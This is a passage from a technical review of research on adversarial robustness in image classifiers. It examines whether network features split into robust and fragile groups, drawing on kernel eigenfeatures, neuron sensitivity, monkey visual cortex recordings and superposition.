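For CIFAR-10, Tsilivis and Kempe used 5,000 images of cars and 5,000 of aeroplanes, and kernels for several fully connected and convolutional networks. They measured each eigenfeature's usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images, with 50% being chance. For robustness, they measured its accuracy after an attack aimed at that eigenfeature alone. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full radius in the direction that does most damage according to the gradient:

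$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

The attack takes a single step, here with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A plot then shows the 100 eigenfeatures with the largest eigenvalues, with robustness on one axis and usefulness on the other.

The eigenfeatures with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, as in the linear case. Since a network learns these first, this would explain why networks become more accurate and less robust as standard training continues. Tsilivis and Kempe could interpret some of the top eigenfeatures: the fourth seemed to respond to an image's main colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The plots also show many eigenfeatures that are useful but not robust, and their gradients look like random patterns. The results were similar for all the architectures, and for handwritten digits from MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

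Tsilivis and Kempe's plots for car versus aeroplane have a robustness axis that runs from 0 to 0.6. Coloured boxes separate the useful robust features from the rest, but they call these boxes arbitrary and use them only as a visual aid. They do not say whether the points form clusters, and they report no test for a gap.

Tsilivis and Kempe also set a very low threshold for robustness. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack is clearly above zero, because the adversary cannot make it fail on every image. In a two-class task, a feature with 28% accuracy under attack is wrong much more often than right. In the example above, that feature's break radius is only half the attack radius, so Ilyas and colleagues would call it non-robust. A feature that Tsilivis and Kempe count as robust at 8/255 could therefore have a break radius of 4/255.

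The plots are also unrepresentative because they show only the top 1% of the 10,000 eigenfeatures (one per training image). The other 99% are probably less robust on average, since robust eigenfeatures are concentrated at the top. A cluster of points near zero robustness is weak evidence for a separate group, because every feature that breaks at perturbations far smaller than 8/255 scores about zero.

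### Classifiers built only from robust eigenfeatures

Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by keeping the robust eigenfeatures and discarding the rest, which we might expect to work if eigenfeatures fell into a robust group and a non-robust one. They ranked the eigenfeatures by accuracy under attack and built a series of classifiers, each adding the next few most robust eigenfeatures.

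On cars and aeroplanes, the classifiers gained some robustness, and were most robust with an intermediate number of eigenfeatures. We would expect this if adding robust features helps and fragile ones hurts, whether or not there is a gap between them. On MNIST with all ten digits, no number of eigenfeatures gave a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a standard network are probably not enough for robust classification, and that something like adversarial training is needed.

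The low threshold may explain part of this failure. Suppose each eigenfeature in a two-class task had positive robust usefulness γ at the attack radius. Their sum would then have positive robust usefulness as well, because the adversary must use the same perturbation against all of them. It cannot do more damage to the sum than separate, tailor-made perturbations would do in total. So perhaps few of the highest-ranked eigenfeatures on MNIST are robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. (The argument is not conclusive, because MNIST has ten classes and a feature can correlate with the label without being very accurate.)

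Adversarial training also changes the eigenfeatures. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of an ordinary six-layer convolutional network as it learned CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With adversarial training, the kernel changed faster at first and then almost stopped changing. The squares of its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the sum of all squared eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe infer that the network learned new robust features and relied more on the most robust ones.

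This matters for the earlier two-coordinate example, which treats features as fixed and lets training change only their weights. In a real network, the break radii may have to be remeasured at every training radius. However, the high share of the top 20 eigenvalues is not evidence that they form a separate group. They would still make up about 97% of the sum of squares if the i-th eigenvalue were proportional to 1/i, which leaves no unusual gap after the twentieth.

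### Neurons in artificial networks

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, score single neurons without using labels. Their measure is based on mutual information, which describes how much a neuron's output g(X) reveals about the input X. A neuron's vulnerability is the largest amount of information that an adversary can remove:

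$$I(X;g(X)) - \inf_{X'} I(X';g(X'))$$

Here X′ is the input images after the adversary has changed each by at most ε. Zhu and colleagues estimated both terms for the 128 neurons in the second layer of a small convolutional network and plotted the distribution of the scores separately for standard and adversarially trained networks.

They report a clear difference between the two kinds of network, which they say is greater in higher layers. But they do not quantify the shape of either distribution or test whether the scores form two groups. The neurons they plotted are also far from the representation layer, and each plot averages over two networks. If each network had a gap at a slightly different score, averaging could hide both gaps.

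A label-free score also does not measure robust usefulness. A neuron that reliably detects a blue background has low vulnerability even if the background is unrelated to the label. A gap in vulnerability scores could therefore separate two groups of neurons that are equally useless for classification, while the scores of useful neurons are spread evenly.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, studied the representation layer itself. For each neuron i, they measured how far a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε can move its response rᵢ, on average over images x, and divided by the standard deviation σᵢ of its responses to ordinary images:

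$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} |r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\right]$$

This sensitivity doesn't use labels either, but for a linear feature, the break radius equals ρε divided by the sensitivity. Since ρ is at most 1, if an adversary can move a linear neuron by ten standard deviations at radius ε, the neuron's break radius is at most ε/10.

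In a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the perturbations moved the neurons by more than ten standard deviations on average. Neurons in two networks adversarially trained at ℓ2 radius 3 were much less sensitive. For all three networks, Guo and colleagues give only the mean and standard deviation across neurons, which are compatible with many distributions. For example, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 could come from a single bell-shaped group, or from two equal groups of neurons with sensitivities of 5 and 15.

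### Neurons in the visual cortex of a monkey

Guo and colleagues compared these networks with a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that they regard as loosely equivalent to the representation layer. They used electrodes to record from 21 sites there while the monkey looked at ordinary and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each.

Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so the researchers fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the recorded responses and used that model to design perturbations for each site. After each day of recording, they refitted the model to the new responses and designed stronger perturbations.

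The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the neurons of the standard network, but slightly more sensitive than those of the adversarially trained networks. The sites could be more sensitive than measured, because the perturbations came from an imperfect model.

Guo and colleagues published a separate curve for each IT site and describe the sites as similarly sensitive. Sensitivity varied between sites, but it rose significantly between radius 1 and radius 10 at all 21, so a few fragile sites cannot account for the whole average. The sample is small, however, and if one neuron in ten belonged to a separate robust group, 21 sites would have an 11% chance of including none of them.

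They also measured something close to a break radius. At 17 sites, they altered photographs from categories that the site responded to weakly, to raise its response. Raising it to the level of the site's preferred categories took a perturbation with an average ℓ2 length of 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6). At one site, a perturbation of length 2.5 made it respond to pictures of dogs as strongly as to its preferred images. The altered images usually did not look like the preferred categories.

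These results come from one animal, and an electrode can pick up several neurons at once. This mixing of signals could make the recording sites look more alike than the individual neurons are.

### Weak attacks overstate robustness

As with whole networks, a feature's measured robustness is only an upper estimate. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) report that their standard CIFAR-10 network kept 55.2% accuracy under FGSM but only 2.6% under PGD. A network trained against FGSM kept 85.3% and 10.4%, respectively. (They give a radius of 4, presumably out of 255, for FGSM but none for PGD, so part of the difference may come from a larger perturbation.) Because of this gap, they used PGD to measure how far perturbations change the features in each layer, but they report only averages.

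Weak attacks can also change the shape of a distribution. A single FGSM step is the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear feature, but it works less well on a feature whose gradient changes direction nearby. Even if all features had the same break radius, some would then score as robust because they are curved and others as fragile because they are nearly linear. If the scoring errors varied more randomly from feature to feature, they could instead hide a real gap.

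Tsilivis and Kempe scored their eigenfeatures with FGSM, so the scores may overstate robustness. Some of their other results suggest that the error is small. When they computed perturbations from the full kernel and tested them on classifiers built from a few eigenfeatures, FGSM and ten-step PGD reduced accuracy equally.

Guo and colleagues used far stronger attacks on artificial neurons. They started each attack from 100 random points, took 250 steps from each and kept the best result. Attack quality also mattered in their recordings from the monkey, where perturbations at ℓ2 radius 1 moved the responses 2.7 times as far on the sixth day as on the second because the model used to design them had improved.

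### The scores depend on which directions count as features

A representation layer with two neurons can store the same information in many ways, and the neurons' break radii differ from one to the next. Take two uncorrelated linear features, A and B, each with usefulness 0.5 and variance 1, whose gradients are perpendicular. Their ℓ2 break radii are 1 and 0.1. One network has a neuron for each. Other networks rotate the layer by an angle θ, so that their neurons are

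$$n_1 = \cos\theta\,A + \sin\theta\,B \qquad\qquad n_2 = -\sin\theta\,A + \cos\theta\,B$$

The neurons then have these properties:

| Rotation θ | Usefulness of n₁ | Break radius of n₁ | Usefulness of n₂ | Break radius of n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 15° | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 | – |

At radius 0.5, the first network has one robust neuron and the other three have none. A final linear layer can still recover A exactly from each network by computing cos θ · n₁ − sin θ · n₂, so all four can make the same predictions and resist the same perturbations.

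In a large layer, rotation can hide a perfect split. Suppose it has 2,000 uncorrelated features with perpendicular gradients, 1,000 as sensitive as A and 1,000 as sensitive as B. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1 can move a feature of the first kind by 0.5 standard deviations and one of the second kind by 5. After a random rotation, each neuron is a mixture of all 2,000 features. Nearly all the neurons then have a sensitivity within 5% of 3.55, so a histogram of their sensitivities would have one narrow peak. Less thorough mixing would spread the neurons between 0.5 and 5, producing the false continuum described earlier.

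Real layers need not be randomly rotated. Most networks apply a simple function to each neuron separately, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This treats the neurons differently from other directions in the layer, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

One solution is to use scores that do not change when the layer is rotated. For a linear layer, we can rescale the outputs so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then compute the singular values of the weight matrix. These are the sensitivities in a set of perpendicular directions determined by the matrix. In the two-neuron example, they are 0.5 and 5 for every angle θ. A gap between singular values would be better evidence for two groups than a gap between neurons' scores, though singular values do not measure usefulness. In a deep network, the gradients change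 from image to image, so we would need to average over many images.

Kernel eigenfeatures have the same advantage, because the kernel depends on the representation layer only through dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. But the scores still depend on the choice of directions. The eigenvectors divide the prediction by eigenvalue, not by robustness, and dividing the same prediction another way would give different scores. If two eigenvalues are equal, even the eigenvectors are not unique.

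### Superposition

Neurons are an even less natural choice of feature if a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, and possibly the main one. The paper treats a feature as a direction in a layer's space of activations. A layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. Activating one feature also partly activates the features that overlap with it. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is usually true for ordinary images.

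An adversary can activate many features slightly at the same time. Suppose that a target feature overlaps by κ₁, κ₂ and so on with the others, that each feature responds to its own perpendicular direction in pixel space with equal strength, and that interference on ordinary images is negligible. For a linear readout, the overlaps reduce the target's ℓ2 break radius by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa_1^2+\kappa_2^2+\dots}}$$

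With 100 overlaps of 0.1, the break radius falls to 71% of its original value, and with 100 overlaps of 0.3, it falls to 32%. The features would therefore split into two groups only if their overlaps did too.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that represent 100 input features with 20 neurons. They could control superposition through the data, because such networks use more of it when fewer features are active at once. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations one tenth as long as the average input. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and a network trained without it had about twice the average interference of a robust one.

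The one exception to this relationship is that vulnerability dips when the features form antipodal pairs, in which two features share one direction with opposite signs. Networks with equal amounts of superposition can therefore differ in robustness. If different parts of a real network had different regular arrangements, its break radii might form clusters even though overlaps can take any value. Gorton and Lewis measure vulnerability for whole networks and do not report how it varies between features.

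Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence for real networks. They took ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their layers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and write that they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks have simpler activations, which would be easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped just as much.

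Attacks on ResNet-18 also activated more of the autoencoder's directions, as the interference account predicts. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, and images altered with PGD activated 351. FGSM, a weaker attack, raised the average only to 128, so a study that used it alone would have missed nearly all of the effect.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in synthetic settings, superposition is enough to make networks vulnerable to adversarial attack. It also finds that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. On this account, some of a feature's fragility comes from how the network stores it rather than from its relation to the images.

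A gap in robustness scores is hard to interpret because it may come from training rather than from the data. In a 2026 superposition experiment, adversarial training dropped some of 100 identically distributed features. The kept and dropped features would look like two groups, although the data contained no such groups.

The directions found by sparse autoencoders would be natural features to use in a histogram of break radii, since they are meant to separate features that share neurons. But the result depends on how many directions the autoencoder may use and how many can be active at once. A gap that appeared for neurons, kernel eigenfeatures and autoencoder directions alike would be much harder to attribute to the method used to find the features.
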